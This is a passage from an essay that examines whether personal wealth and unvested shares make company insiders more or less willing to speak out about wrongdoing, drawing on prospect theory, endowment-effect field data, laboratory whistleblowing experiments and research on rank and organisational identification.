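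He also discussed officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration. The administration tolerated some of them as official dissenters. Colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance, while the government could reassure itself that it had heard the other side. These officials' voice had little force because they made no credible threat to leave.

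Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an insider softened a decision in a private meeting or only believes she did. One useful sign is whether she decided beforehand what would make her object openly or resign, and kept to it. New share grants make keeping to it harder, because each one gives her a financial reason to believe the arguments for staying.

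## Experiments on loss aversion and pay not yet received

The logarithmic calculations measured a loss by the wealth that remains. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, starts from the change in wealth instead. People judge gains and losses against a level of wealth called the reference point, and they tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion.

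Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how strong it is. If *x* is the size of the change, the values are

gain: *x*^0.88

loss: −2.25 × *x*^0.88

Because the exponent is slightly below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. The loss weight of 2.25 means losing a sum feels two and a quarter times as bad as gaining it feels good.

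These numbers are medians for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and certain sums. They received a flat $25, and the gains and losses, which went up to about $400, were hypothetical. The typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202.

### Stakes in the millions

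The table applies the formula to the four invented insiders' stakes, in millions of dollars. The last column shows what the same money is worth if the insider sees it as a gain she never receives.

| Insider | Stake | Value if it feels like a loss | Value if it feels like a gain forgone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| B and C | 5 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| D | 30 | 44.9 | 19.9 |

Savings don't enter the formula, so B and C feel the same loss, although C has $30 million in the bank and B has $5 million. With logarithmic utility, C's loss was only about a quarter of B's. D's loss is now nearly 11 times A's, whereas they were almost equal with logarithmic utility. If insiders think this way, having savings doesn't make losing a stake any less painful.

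Students' choices among sums of a few hundred dollars are weak evidence for that conclusion. Someone with $5 million and someone with $30 million might react alike to losing $100 but very differently to losing $5 million. Researchers can't easily test this, because they would have to take large amounts of money from their participants. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session, but none of the bets could lose them money. None of the experiments described here put millions of dollars at risk or gave participants any wrongdoing to expose.

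Loss aversion can also be combined with the logarithm. Suppose B and C each weigh a fall in utility, rather than in dollars, 2.25 times as heavily as an equal rise. B's loss grows from 0.54 to 1.21 and C's from 0.15 to 0.33. Both become more reluctant to speak, but C is still much freer to do so than B. A financial cushion stops helping only if people count the loss in dollars and ignore what they have left, which seems unlikely when the loss would determine whether they can afford a house.

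Prospect theory also describes how people weigh risks such as retaliation. Tversky and Kahneman found that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. By their estimates for losses, people treat a 5% chance as if it were about 11%, and a 90% chance as if it were about 77%. An insider might therefore keep quiet because of a remote risk of dismissal.

Someone who expects to lose her shares anyway, perhaps because she will be out of a job before they vest, may take risks she would otherwise refuse. When a large loss was likely, each of the 25 students usually chose to gamble on avoiding it rather than accept a smaller, certain loss. Tversky and Kahneman cite a similar result for oil executives, who considered much larger, though hypothetical, sums.

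### Do unvested shares already feel owned?

If C doesn't yet regard her $5 million in unvested shares as hers, forfeiting them weighs 4.1 instead of 9.3 in her decision. The pressure on her to keep quiet is then less than half as strong, though the shares and the contract are the same.

Two of the choices that Tversky and Kahneman gave their students show how much the reference point matters. In the first, the students started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. To accept a possible loss of $50 instead of $20, they wanted the prize to rise from $50 to $112, or about $2 for each extra dollar at risk. The researchers then added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose anything. The worst outcome again fell by $30, from $50 to $20, but the students wanted only $29 more on the prize. In a second pair of choices, the amount they wanted per dollar fell less, from about $2 to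 $1.35.

Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of how people choose a reference point, so their formula can't settle whether insiders count unvested shares as already theirs. An insider might also feel she owns only some of them. Suppose C regards half of the $5 million as hers. Keeping all the shares then feels like a gain of $2.5 million, worth 2.2, and forfeiting them feels like a loss of $2.5 million, worth −5.0. The difference is 7.3, which is closer to the figure for full ownership than to the figure for none.

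In *A behavioral agency model of managerial risk taking*, Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia (1998) combined prospect theory with economic ideas about corporate control to explain how much risk executives take. In this model, as Larraza-Kintana, Wiseman and colleagues (2007) explain in *Disentangling Compensation and Employment Risks Using the Behavioral Agency Model*, managers treat reliable pay, such as salary, as their own because their standard of living depends on it. They are less likely to treat pay that varies a lot from year to year this way.

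That would suggest that managers don't feel they own unvested shares, but stock options are an exception in the model. An option is the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Once the market price rises above that price, the model assumes that managers immediately count part of the paper profit as their own wealth, even though they haven't bought or sold anything.

Larraza-Kintana and colleagues tested the model by writing to the chief executives of 1,184 companies that had listed on the stock market between 1993 and 1995. The 108 who replied rated how risky nine kinds of decision were for their company, such as taking on debt or buying an unrelated business, and how often the company made them. Chief executives with more valuable unexercised options took fewer risks, as the model predicts. Those who strongly agreed that their jobs had been in danger took more, which fits the idea that people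 gamble when they already expect a loss. But only 9% replied, and the survey can't show that the options made them cautious, because cautious people may hold on to their options for longer.

*Does Greater Risk-Bearing in Stock Option Compensation Reduce the Influence of Problem Framing* (Wright, Sawers and Zamora, 2011) reports an experiment in which 108 MBA students acted as managers. Some held stock options with a paper profit, and others held options with none. When the company faced losses, the students with a paper profit chose less risky projects than the others did.

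A later study by Geoffrey Martin, Gomez-Mejia and Wiseman involved sums closer to D's $30 million. According to Chief Executive's *Stock Market’s Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs*, a rise in a chief executive's current option wealth from $13.5 million to $42.5 million was associated with an 18% fall in risk-taking. The researchers thought that such chief executives see fewer ways to add to their wealth and become preoccupied with keeping it. The prospect of further option gains, by contrast, encouraged risk-taking, Chief Executive reports. Speaking out seldom brings an insider financial gain, so the caution seems more likely than the risk-taking to carry over to dissent. Even the caution may not carry over fully, since insiders may have a moral reason to speak out that chief executives lack when considering a risky acquisition.

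A paper profit also differs from unvested pay, which the employee can't yet cash in. Devers, Wiseman and Holmes (2007) studied unvested pay more directly in *The effects of endowment and loss aversion in managerial stock option valuation*. They found that people valued options they held but could not yet exercise more highly than options they were offered, and above the values given by standard pricing formulas. General optimism about the share price can't easily explain the gap between held and offered options, because it should raise the value people put on both. This is fairly good evidence that people can feel they own pay before they have earned the right to use it. But the finding concerns how people value options, and someone who overvalues hers by a few thousand dollars might still give them up to speak out about a serious wrong.

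Vested shares are a simpler case because the employee already owns them. If a company threatens to cancel them, as OpenAI did in its former exit agreement, the higher value in the table should apply.

### Winners who kept their shares

The most striking evidence on how people treat shares they own comes from India, where companies sometimes have to allocate shares by lottery when they list. If small investors ask for far more shares than the company has set aside for them, dividing the shares proportionally would leave many with less than the minimum lot, so these investors enter a draw instead. Winners buy the minimum lot at the issue price, and losers get their money back.

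*Endowment Effects in the Field* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2017) tracks about 1.5 million of these investors through 54 listings between 2007 and 2012. In the Barak Valley Cements listing, small investors asked for almost 38 times as many shares as were available to them. Applicants for the smallest lot had a 2.7% chance of getting it.

Since chance decided who won, the two groups should have had the same opinion of the shares on average. Once trading began, winners could sell and losers could buy, so similar proportions of each group should soon have held the shares. But at the end of the first month, 62.4% of winners and only 1% of losers held them. After six months the figures were 46.6% and 1.6%, and after two years the gap was still about 35 percentage points. Economists call this an endowment effect, meaning that people value something more highly because they own it.

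The inconvenience of selling may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The gap was still about 30 percentage points among investors who had been making more than 30 trades a month, and winners were also more likely to buy extra shares than losers were to buy any. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Among investors who had received shares in more than 30 earlier listings, winners still held 27% of their allotment at the end of the month, compared with 7% for losers. In an earlier version of the paper, Anagol and colleagues reported that the effect also persisted among wealthy investors.

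These results suggest that insiders may be slow to turn a stake into a cushion. Ruth, the invented engineer, sells all her shares on the day her lock-up ends, but a real engineer might keep most of them and remain exposed to the company's share price for years. Keeping the shares was a poor decision on average in India, because their price fell after trading began. Ruth has much stronger reasons to sell than the winners there, because she has $1.4 million in a single company and they received shares worth about $150 on average.

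Loss aversion may not be the main reason the winners kept their shares. If investors judged the shares against the issue price, the gap between winners and losers should have disappeared when the market price stayed close to the issue price. The gap narrowed in some groups but didn't disappear. Anagol and colleagues thought "warm glow" theories, in which owning something makes it more attractive, were more promising. Either explanation would make an insider reluctant to give up her shares, but only loss aversion predicts that the reluctance depends on her reference point.

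That reference point can move with the share price. Core and Guay (2000), in *Stock Option Plans for Non-Executive Employees*, found that employees exercised more options when the share price hit a one-year high, even after controlling for recent returns and economic reasons to exercise. This suggests that employees compare the current price with past prices as well as with the price when they received the options.

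When Ruth's lock-up ends, her 35,000 remaining shares are worth $1.225 million more than when she joined, but $350,000 less than on the day the company listed. If she judges the shares by their listing-day value, she may feel she has lost money, even though the grant made her a millionaire.

### How large and how common loss aversion is

Later research has mostly found a loss weight somewhat below 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs changed the result much.

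Two smaller reviews produced lower estimates of loss aversion, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). Neumann and Böckenholt examined 33 studies of consumers choosing between brands and estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart examined 17 studies of gambles and estimated 1.31.

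With the average loss-aversion coefficient that Brown and colleagues found, C's loss of $5 million is worth 8.1 instead of 9.3. With a coefficient of 1.31, it is worth 5.4, only about a third more than the 4.1 for a forgone gain. It would then matter much less whether insiders feel that they own their unvested shares.

The marketing scholars David Gal and Derek Rucker went further in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), disputing that losses generally outweigh gains. They argued that many findings attributed to loss aversion have other possible explanations. People may keep what they have out of inertia. Owners may also ask for more than buyers will pay because they know the market price. If two people each value a mug at $3 and shops charge $7, the one who owns a mug will want $7 for it and the other will offer $3. Neither explanation works well for the Indian lotteries, where winners and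 losers faced the same market price and even frequent traders held on. But Gal and Rucker are right that an endowment effect doesn't by itself prove loss aversion.

In a reply, *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues reported evidence of loss aversion in five large samples, though it was weaker among people who knew more about what they were choosing. Staff who understand share grants well might therefore be less afraid of losing them, although the experienced Indian investors still tended to hold on to their shares.

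People also differ widely in how loss averse they are. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that about half were loss tolerant, meaning they didn't weigh losses more heavily than gains. Loss aversion was more common among people with higher cognitive ability, so it may be more common among engineers than in the population as a whole. Still, a secret can come out if just one employee doesn't mind the loss, so the average employee's loss aversion may be a poor predictor of whether anyone will speak.

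There is some evidence that wealth makes people more averse to losses. Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann tested 660 customers of a car manufacturer for *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices* (2022). Loss aversion rose with age, income and wealth, and fell with education. If this holds for insiders, rich ones might be more attached to their stakes than the formula implies. But the gambles involved only a few euros, and loss aversion could instead increase wealth if people who dislike losses save more.

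### Taking risks with recent gains

Sudden wealth might have the opposite effect. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990 that people who had just won money were often more willing to gamble with it. They called this the house money effect, after casino gamblers who treat their winnings as the casino's money.

The value function shows why this could happen. Suppose an insider's shares have just risen by $5 million and speaking out would cost her $2 million. If she still compares her wealth with what it was before the rise, speaking out shrinks her gain from $5 million to $3 million, which lowers the function's value by 1.5. Once she has got used to the money, the same $2 million counts as a loss and lowers the value by 4.1. She would therefore be most willing to speak soon after the share price rises, and less willing as she got used to her new wealth.

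Nobody knows how long that adjustment takes for someone who has made millions. Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia's model assumes that managers immediately count at least part of a paper gain as their own. Larraza-Kintana and colleagues trace this idea of "instant endowment" to the same article by Thaler and Johnson. The two ideas lead to opposite predictions about a newly rich employee, and the caution of chief executives in the later studies fits instant endowment better.

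The comparison with a casino may also be misleading. A gambler risks her winnings because she hopes to win more, whereas an insider who speaks out usually has no money to gain. The insider might happily invest a recent windfall in a friend's start-up and still be unwilling to lose it in a dispute with her employer.

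## Experiments in which people can report wrongdoing at a cost

Economists have set up simulated companies in the laboratory to study dissent directly, since the gamblers and shareholders in the earlier studies had no wrongdoing to report. One participant plays a manager who can take money meant for someone else. Another plays an employee who sees this happen and can report it, but earns less by doing so. The researcher can count both the people who speak up and those who keep quiet.

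### A stolen donation

Bartuli, Mir Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, ran an experiment of this kind with 222 students at the University of Paderborn, Germany. They worked in pairs, supposedly in the South African branch of a large company. Those who were better at guessing the number of marbles in a jar became managers. Each pair counted digits on a screen and earned 10 units of play money a round, 6 for the manager and 4 for the employee. Eight units were worth one euro.

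From the sixth round to the sixteenth, head office also gave the manager 10 units a round to pass on to a real charity for children who had lost their parents to HIV. If the manager kept this money, the employee received 4 of the 10 units and could either accept them or report the theft. A report always secured that donation and all later ones for the charity, but it also split up the pair and cut the employee's pay from 4 units a round to 3. If the manager began stealing in round six, an employee who never reported it would finish with 108 units and one who reported it at once with 54, a difference of €6.75.

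Of the 111 managers, 88 kept a donation at least once, and 33 of their employees (37.5%) reported them. Only 10 reported at the first opportunity, while the other 23 took their share for a while first.

A late report cost the employee less, only €0.50 by the last round, but it also did less good. It was worth 110 units to the charity in round six and 10 in round sixteen, and at either time the charity gained at least two units for each one the employee gave up. This smaller benefit makes employees who waited less like an engineer who waits for her shares to vest, though they too might seem to have built up a cushion before speaking. Employees whose managers began stealing in round eleven or later reported less often (7 of 29, against 26 of 59), although reporting cost them less. They also had fewer chances to report.

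After the game, the students filled in a questionnaire on honesty-humility, a personality trait that combines sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. Employees who had reported averaged 3.38 out of 5, and those who had stayed silent averaged 3.00. An extra point was associated with a 37 to 45 percentage point higher chance of reporting, and the questions about fairness and greed accounted for most of this link. Some students may have described themselves to match what they had just done. If the link is real, it adds another confounder, because people who care little about money may be less likely to get rich and more likely to report. A simple comparison of rich and poor insiders could therefore understate how much wealth encourages reporting.

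### Rewards and an audience

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) recruited 471 students in California. Some formed companies of one manager and two employees, and six in each session played members of the public. The manager could double the company's shared fund by breaking the law, but this took 2 units from each member of the public. The employees got part of the proceeds. Reporting the manager cost an employee 5 units ($2.50) and the manager 14 units, and the victims got nothing back.

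Butler and colleagues varied three things. Some employees could earn a reward of 10 units for reporting, which left them 5 units better off. Some knew that members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported. And in some sessions the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| Situation | No reward | Reward | Change in percentage points |
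|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public unaware of its loss, no messages | 19% | 59% | +40 |
| Public unaware of its loss, messages | 9% | 40% | +31 |
| Public aware of its loss, no messages | 23% | 21% | −2 |
| Public aware of its loss, messages | 18% | 57% | +39 |

The reward had a large effect in three of the four situations. Butler and colleagues speculated that one possible reason for the exception was that the reward weakened employees' moral reasons for reporting. On average, the prospect of messages from the public lowered reporting by about 15 percentage points when the public was unaware of its loss, and raised it by about 16 when the public was aware.

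A reward goes only to someone who reports, whereas a person has their savings whether or not they report. So these results show that people respond to the financial cost of reporting, but not that the cost deters richer people less. Money also isn't the only influence. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards for reporting and fines for staying silent increased reporting, but so did a simple command to report.

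Another of Butler and colleagues' results bears on Near and Miceli's idea that generous pay can leave employees feeling indebted. Before the manager had a chance to break the law, the members of each company worked on a set of puzzles, and everyone earned money for each puzzle that at least one member solved. An employee whose company scored twice as much as she did was about 15 percentage points less willing to report than one who had matched the company's score. But the researchers did not vary this gap at random, and weaker performers may differ in other ways.

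Without a reward, 9% to 23% of the Californian employees were willing to report, compared with 37.5% in Paderborn, where a report could cost more. The Paderborn students could save donations by reporting and had up to 11 chances to do so, while the Californians could only punish the manager. At the first opportunity, 11% of the Paderborn employees reported, which is close to the Californian figures. The Californians also committed to a decision before they knew what their manager would do. About 8% of managers broke the law, and only three reports took effect.

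### Promises of protection

If fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, they should be more willing to report when legal or company protection makes retaliation less likely, or when a financial cushion makes it easier to bear. Eileen Taylor and Cynthia Guthrie tested protection by asking 283 adults to imagine working for a company that seemed to be committing fraud. Half were promised protection. Separately, some were offered a payment for reporting, based on either their salary or the size of the fraud.

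Shipman (2015), in *Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing*, reports that the promise of protection made people significantly more likely to say they would report inside the company, though this depended largely on whether they trusted the company. The payments made no significant difference. Everyone then received a much larger offer of money, which persuaded only people who had already been offered a smaller amount. Taylor thought the first offer had led them to treat reporting as an economic decision. The published version, *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, adds that money increased trust in the company when the threat of retaliation was low, but not when it was high.

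An experiment with newly qualified auditors, described by the American Accounting Association, had the opposite result. Auditors who read an assurance that there would be no retaliation rated their likelihood of reporting at 5.09 out of 9, compared with 5.97 for those who read nothing about retaliation. The assurance may have made them think about the danger of retaliation. The researchers also tested job security, which is about the closest these experiments come to a financial cushion, and found no significant effect. They conceded that such new auditors may have found job security hard to relate to.

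### Managers who hold shares

Companies often pay managers in restricted stock, which they can't sell until a set period has passed. Rose, Brink and Norman gave a reason to expect managers with unrestricted shares to be less willing to report fraud, even though those shares are easy to turn into money to fall back on. A manager who discovers a fraud and can sell may choose to do so before the price falls instead of reporting it. A manager who can't sell will still own the shares if the fraud comes out later. Selling is a form of exit, and like the Nigerian businesses that switched to trucks, a manager who sells no longer has much reason to get the problem fixed.

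Suppose a manager knows of a fraud at her company and holds $1 million of its shares. The price will fall by 20% if the fraud comes out now, or by 50% if it grows and comes out in two years. If she can't sell, reporting costs her $200,000, and staying silent costs her $500,000 if the fraud comes out anyway. Ignoring retaliation, she does better by reporting if she thinks the chance of later exposure is above 40%. A reward of $100,000 lowers that threshold to 20%. If she can sell today, she can keep her $1 million by selling and staying silent. The sale would probably be illegal insider trading, and reporting the fraud might draw attention to it.

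The experiment supported this reasoning only in part. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) found that restricted stock could make managers more likely to report than unrestricted stock when large rewards were available, such as those under the US Dodd–Frank Act. They warned that without large rewards, restricted stock could undermine whistleblowing. This warning is more relevant to an employee who publicly criticises a lawful but dangerous product, because she has no such reward to claim.

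In the draft paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson ran an experiment with 211 people who had received stock options at work. Participants read about a department manager who gets about 80% of her pay in options and finds that her superior is falsifying the accounts. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to use an anonymous hotline. The scenarios differed in when the first options vested and whether the options would be profitable at the current share price.

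| First options vest | Profitable now | Not profitable now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tomorrow | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People with valuable options that were about to vest were the most willing to report, although they seemed to have the most to lose. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that they wanted to stop the damage to the company quickly. But the evidence is weak. The pattern is statistically significant in a standard two-sided test only after adjusting for participants' self-interest, and the vesting date and profitability together account for less than 2% of the variation in the answers. A control group without such options averaged 5.85, not significantly different from the option holders' 5.69. By contrast, according to the trade publication CFO, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found in company records that misreporting firms with an employee whistleblower had granted fewer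 options than those without one.

Scheetz and colleagues also asked the participants whose options were about to vest whether they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud. About 65% said they would, and when asked, 85% recognised that this was insider trading. Participants who planned to sell were about as likely to report the fraud as those who didn't, which counts against the idea that people sell instead of reporting.

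The effect of vesting may also depend on whether the company is publicly traded. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that longer vesting periods were associated with more whistleblowing in public companies and less in private ones. If that is right, the same unvested shares could discourage an employee from reporting before her company goes public and encourage her to report afterwards.

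These scenario studies probably overstate how many people would speak. Every group of option holders averaged at least 5.45 out of 7, but they only had to say what they would do and risked nothing by saying they would report. Bartuli and colleagues cite a review by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran that found large differences between people's intentions to report and what they did. The studies of managers also concern fraud, which shareholders may want to stop early, but an employee who gives a newspaper interview about a risky product may lower the share price without preventing a larger fall later.

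### An experiment that would vary wealth itself

None of these experiments varied how much money people had before they decided whether to report. Comparing students by their own savings wouldn't show the effect of wealth either, because the sums at risk were so small. A loss of €6.75 is about a third of 1% of €2,000, so someone with €2,000 and someone with €20,000 should both find it easy to bear. The students also had no careers or friendships at stake. Bartuli and colleagues acknowledge that their design left out the bullying whistleblowers can face and the experience of being treated as a traitor.

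A direct test would separately vary how much money people have and how much they could lose by reporting. Researchers could randomly give participants either €20 or €200 a few weeks before the experiment, so that they had time to get used to the money. On the day, the researchers would promise each employee a bonus of €20 or €200, with a 50% chance of losing it if she reported her manager. The table shows the expected loss from reporting under the two theories used earlier, assuming that participants count only the money from the experiment. The loss-aversion figures use Tversky and Kahneman's formula without their adjustment for how people weigh probabilities. Figures can be compared only within a column.

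| Cushion | Stake | Logarithmic utility | Loss aversion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| €20 | €20 | 0.35 | 16 |
| €200 | €20 | 0.05 | 16 |
| €20 | €200 | 1.20 | 119 |
| €200 | €200 | 0.35 | 119 |

If the logarithmic model is right, the first and last groups should report equally often, and a larger cushion should increase reporting for a given stake. If people think only about the loss, the cushion should make no difference. Participants may take their other savings into account, which would hide the effect of a €200 cushion. The experiment would therefore work best where €200 is at least a month's income.

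The cushion should come from the researchers, because employees might feel grateful to a manager who gave them money. A further group could receive the same sum from the manager, to measure the effect of gratitude. Some employees could report privately to head office and others in front of the whole room, since wealth may affect private and public objections differently. With about 300 employees, roughly 50% more than Butler and colleagues had, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 25% with the small cushion to 40% with the large one.

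## Rank, status and identification with the organisation

Savings can make an insider more willing to speak out only if she thinks something is wrong. Someone who thinks her company's conduct is acceptable gets no moral relief from speaking and wants nothing changed, so *m* and *b* in the earlier inequality are both zero. Even C, with $30 million, would stay silent. The laboratory experiments avoided this problem by making the theft obvious. In a real company, people often disagree about whether a practice is wrong, and their rank may influence which side they take.

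Organisational identification is how far people merge their sense of self with their organisation. In a widely used questionnaire by the management scholars Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth, respondents report, for example, whether criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult. Identification differs from Hirschman's loyalty, an attachment that delays leaving. An employee who feels no connection with a company may still stay for years because it pays well.

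Jessica Kennedy and Cameron Anderson, in *Hierarchical Rank and Principled Dissent* (2017), argued that promotion can silence people by making them identify more strongly with the organisation. Its faults now reflect on the promoted employee, so she judges its practices more kindly than she used to and eventually sees nothing wrong with them. Because fear plays no part in this, neither personal wealth nor a law against retaliation would change the outcome.

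Kennedy said in an Ethical Systems interview, *Why Promotion Is a Moral Hazard*, that people tend to treat an incompetent decision by their group as a fluke they can put right. But an unethical practice seems to reveal what the group is really like. This is painful for anyone whose self-worth depends on the group, so they look for ways to excuse the practice. She doesn't think they usually do this consciously. She added that senior people have also put more time and energy into the organisation and feel more responsible for its practices, which could strengthen the effect.

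### What federal employees saw and what they reported

Kennedy and Anderson began with a 1992 survey of 11,162 randomly selected US federal employees. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that ran it, asked whether they had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and whom they had told. About 16% had reported wrongdoing to someone. The odds that an executive had done so were about 64% lower than for an employee of the lowest rank. When Kennedy and Anderson excluded reports to family and friends, the gap shrank to 47%. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures are not quite the same as percentages of people.)

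That comparison combines two questions, whether people saw wrongdoing and whether they reported it. Kennedy's earlier doctoral dissertation, *Power and Dissent*, separates them. The survey had five ranks, from trade and labouring staff up to executives. With each step up in rank, the odds of having seen wrongdoing were 22% lower. But among people who had seen it, the odds of reporting it to someone other than a friend, relative or co-worker were 16% higher.

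Overall, 17% of respondents had seen wrongdoing, and 51% of those had reported it. The table uses these rates and the estimated odds to estimate the outcomes for 1,000 employees at each of three ranks. It is approximate because it treats the overall averages as the figures for the middle rank.

| Rank | Saw wrongdoing | Share of those who reported it | Reports per 1,000 employees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
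| Lowest | 252 | 44% | 110 |
| Middle | 170 | 51% | 87 |
| Executive | 111 | 58% | 65 |

Executives who saw wrongdoing were the most likely to report it, yet executives made the fewest reports. A financial cushion makes people less afraid to report what they have seen. If it led every executive who saw wrongdoing to report it, there would be 111 reports per 1,000 executives. The lowest rank already reports at almost exactly that rate, with 44% of those who see wrongdoing reporting it.

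The second step gives some support to the idea that security frees people to speak. Higher-ranking employees placed less importance on protection from reprisals. Once Kennedy took this into account, each increase in rank raised an observer's odds of reporting by only 6%, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. So senior staff seem to have reported more because they were less afraid. But their security came from their position, and the analysis did not include their savings.

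The first step is harder to interpret, because executives may have seen less wrongdoing for reasons unrelated to identification. Kennedy and Anderson acknowledged that senior staff may come across different problems, or may fix problems themselves. A shipyard welder, for example, sees wasted materials that an executive in Washington never hears about. An executive who does hear about the waste can order it to stop, and would then have nothing to report.

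The survey had no question about identification either, so Kennedy used a stand-in, how fairly people thought the agency had treated them over promotions, awards, training and assignments. This accounted for about half of the link between rank and seeing less wrongdoing. But someone who has just been promoted has a reason to think promotions are fair, whether or not she identifies with her agency.

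Federal executives own no shares in their agencies, so they weren't keeping quiet to protect a share price. If rank has a similar effect in companies, some of the silence of rich executives may have little to do with their shares.

### Giving people rank by chance

Experiments can test whether rank itself changes people. In a survey, high-ranking people may be less critical because uncritical people won more promotions. In their second study, Kennedy and Anderson randomly assigned rank to 271 people, and those given high rank were less likely to object to an unethical practice. Their third study, also an experiment, again pointed to identification as one of the reasons.

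Kennedy's dissertation describes similar experiments with more mixed results. In the most successful one, participants believed they belonged to a group that was deciding whether to lie to earn more money from the study. Chance determined who advanced to a position of power. Those who advanced identified more with the group and dissented less than a control group did, while low rank made no difference. The rise in identification explained the fall in dissent.

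People who had advanced also dissented less when their group recommended telling the truth. Rank seems to have made them more inclined to agree with the group, but not more dishonest. If the same holds in companies, promoted staff in an honest firm would defend its honesty, and their reluctance to dissent would be a danger mainly where bad practices have already taken hold.

Another experiment tested whether rank changes people's judgment of right and wrong. Sixty adults, with an average age of about 21, joined what they thought were six-person teams. After short introductions, each divided 10 "leadership points" among the others. Half of them, picked at random, were then falsely told that the team had awarded them 34 points and chosen them as leader. The other half were told nothing about the result.

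The team then played the part of a company facing a hostile takeover. Its rival had offered a truce. The team could meet the rival in good faith, which carried some risk but might earn everyone on both sides $12. Or it could use the truce to build up its defences, which would leave its own members with $12 each and the rival's with $8. Four messages, supposedly from teammates, all favoured exploiting the truce. Participants then gave their own recommendation and later rated the team's decision.

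New leaders rated the decision's ethics at 4.74 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.72 among other participants. They did not rate it as more competent, so they were not simply more positive about everything the team did. Yet they were no less likely to dissent. Having people consider which ethical virtues mattered before they heard from their teammates did not help either. Kennedy suggested that the risk of losing money may have outweighed ethics for both leaders and other participants.

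This experiment supports the claim that people judge a group's conduct more favourably when it has promoted them, but not that they therefore object less. In another of the dissertation's studies, participants who were led to think about power identified more with their group but dissented no less than other participants. Gratitude may also explain the leaders' kinder ratings, since they had just learned that strangers admired them. Still, if a few minutes in a made-up leadership role can shift a moral judgment by a full point, years of real promotions might shift it further.

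### Power that makes people independent

Much of the earlier research on power had suggested the opposite, that powerful people conform less. *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 52 students completed word fragments, and half the students got fragments that spelled words such as "authority" and "boss". All the students then saw example names for pastas, painkillers and nuclear elements and invented new ones, with instructions not to copy the examples. Among students given the power words, 40% of the invented names avoided the examples' endings, compared with 18% among the rest.

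Inventing a name for a pasta has little in common with challenging an employer, but a later experiment was closer to dissent. Powerful participants expressed attitudes that conformed less to other people's opinions. Galinsky and colleagues argued that power makes people less dependent on others and exposes them to fewer threats, so their own views have more influence on what they say. People who think wealth brings independence could make the same argument about money.

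The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that people earn credit with a group by conforming to its norms and contributing to its work, and can later draw on that credit when they disagree. A senior engineer can question a product launch in terms that would end a trainee's career. But she earned that freedom by going along with earlier decisions, and by then she may have come to agree with them.

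Experiments on how people treat objectors support Hollander's view that rank protects them. In Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, participants judged people who refused to go along with something questionable, such as a hiring task with racist and sexist undertones or a project that raised concerns about child labour. Objectors with formal authority seemed warmer than those without it, and received fewer insults and less unfriendliness. Observers expect managers to take a stand and junior employees to comply.

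This protection comes with the job title. An early employee who never managed anyone may own more shares than an executive who arrived later, but her colleagues could still resent her for speaking out of turn. Her wealth would reduce the harm she suffers from retaliation, *L*, but not the chance of retaliation, *r*.

Kennedy argues that the earlier experiments conflict with her results because they usually left out the people who grant power. Reading the word "boss" makes people feel powerful without making them owe that feeling to anyone. In an organisation, colleagues and superiors confer rank, and the person who receives it becomes more open to their influence. Kennedy therefore suggests that people may dissent less when their power comes from the same source as the practice they could object to, and more when the sources differ.

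If money works in the same way, its source should matter as well as its amount. Suppose two engineers each have $10 million, one from selling her employer's shares and the other from an inheritance. In the economic model they are equally free to speak, but the first owes her wealth to the organisation she would be criticising and may find its faults harder to see. Neither Kennedy nor Galinsky tested this, and employees might feel less grateful for shares than for a promotion, since they may see shares as earned.

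The last of Galinsky and colleagues' experiments suggests another way independence could lead to silence. When participants had to argue for a position they disagreed with, the powerful ones felt they had more choice about doing so. This increased their cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of contradicting their own beliefs, and they changed those beliefs to match what they had argued.

An employee who needs her salary can defend a product she dislikes and tell herself that she had no alternative, but a colleague who could retire tomorrow can't. The colleague may resign or object, but she could also persuade herself that the product is fine. In that case, her wealth would weaken her motive to speak out while also reducing the financial risk of doing so. This idea extends a laboratory result about power to personal wealth, so it is only a possibility worth testing.

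### Status that people fear losing

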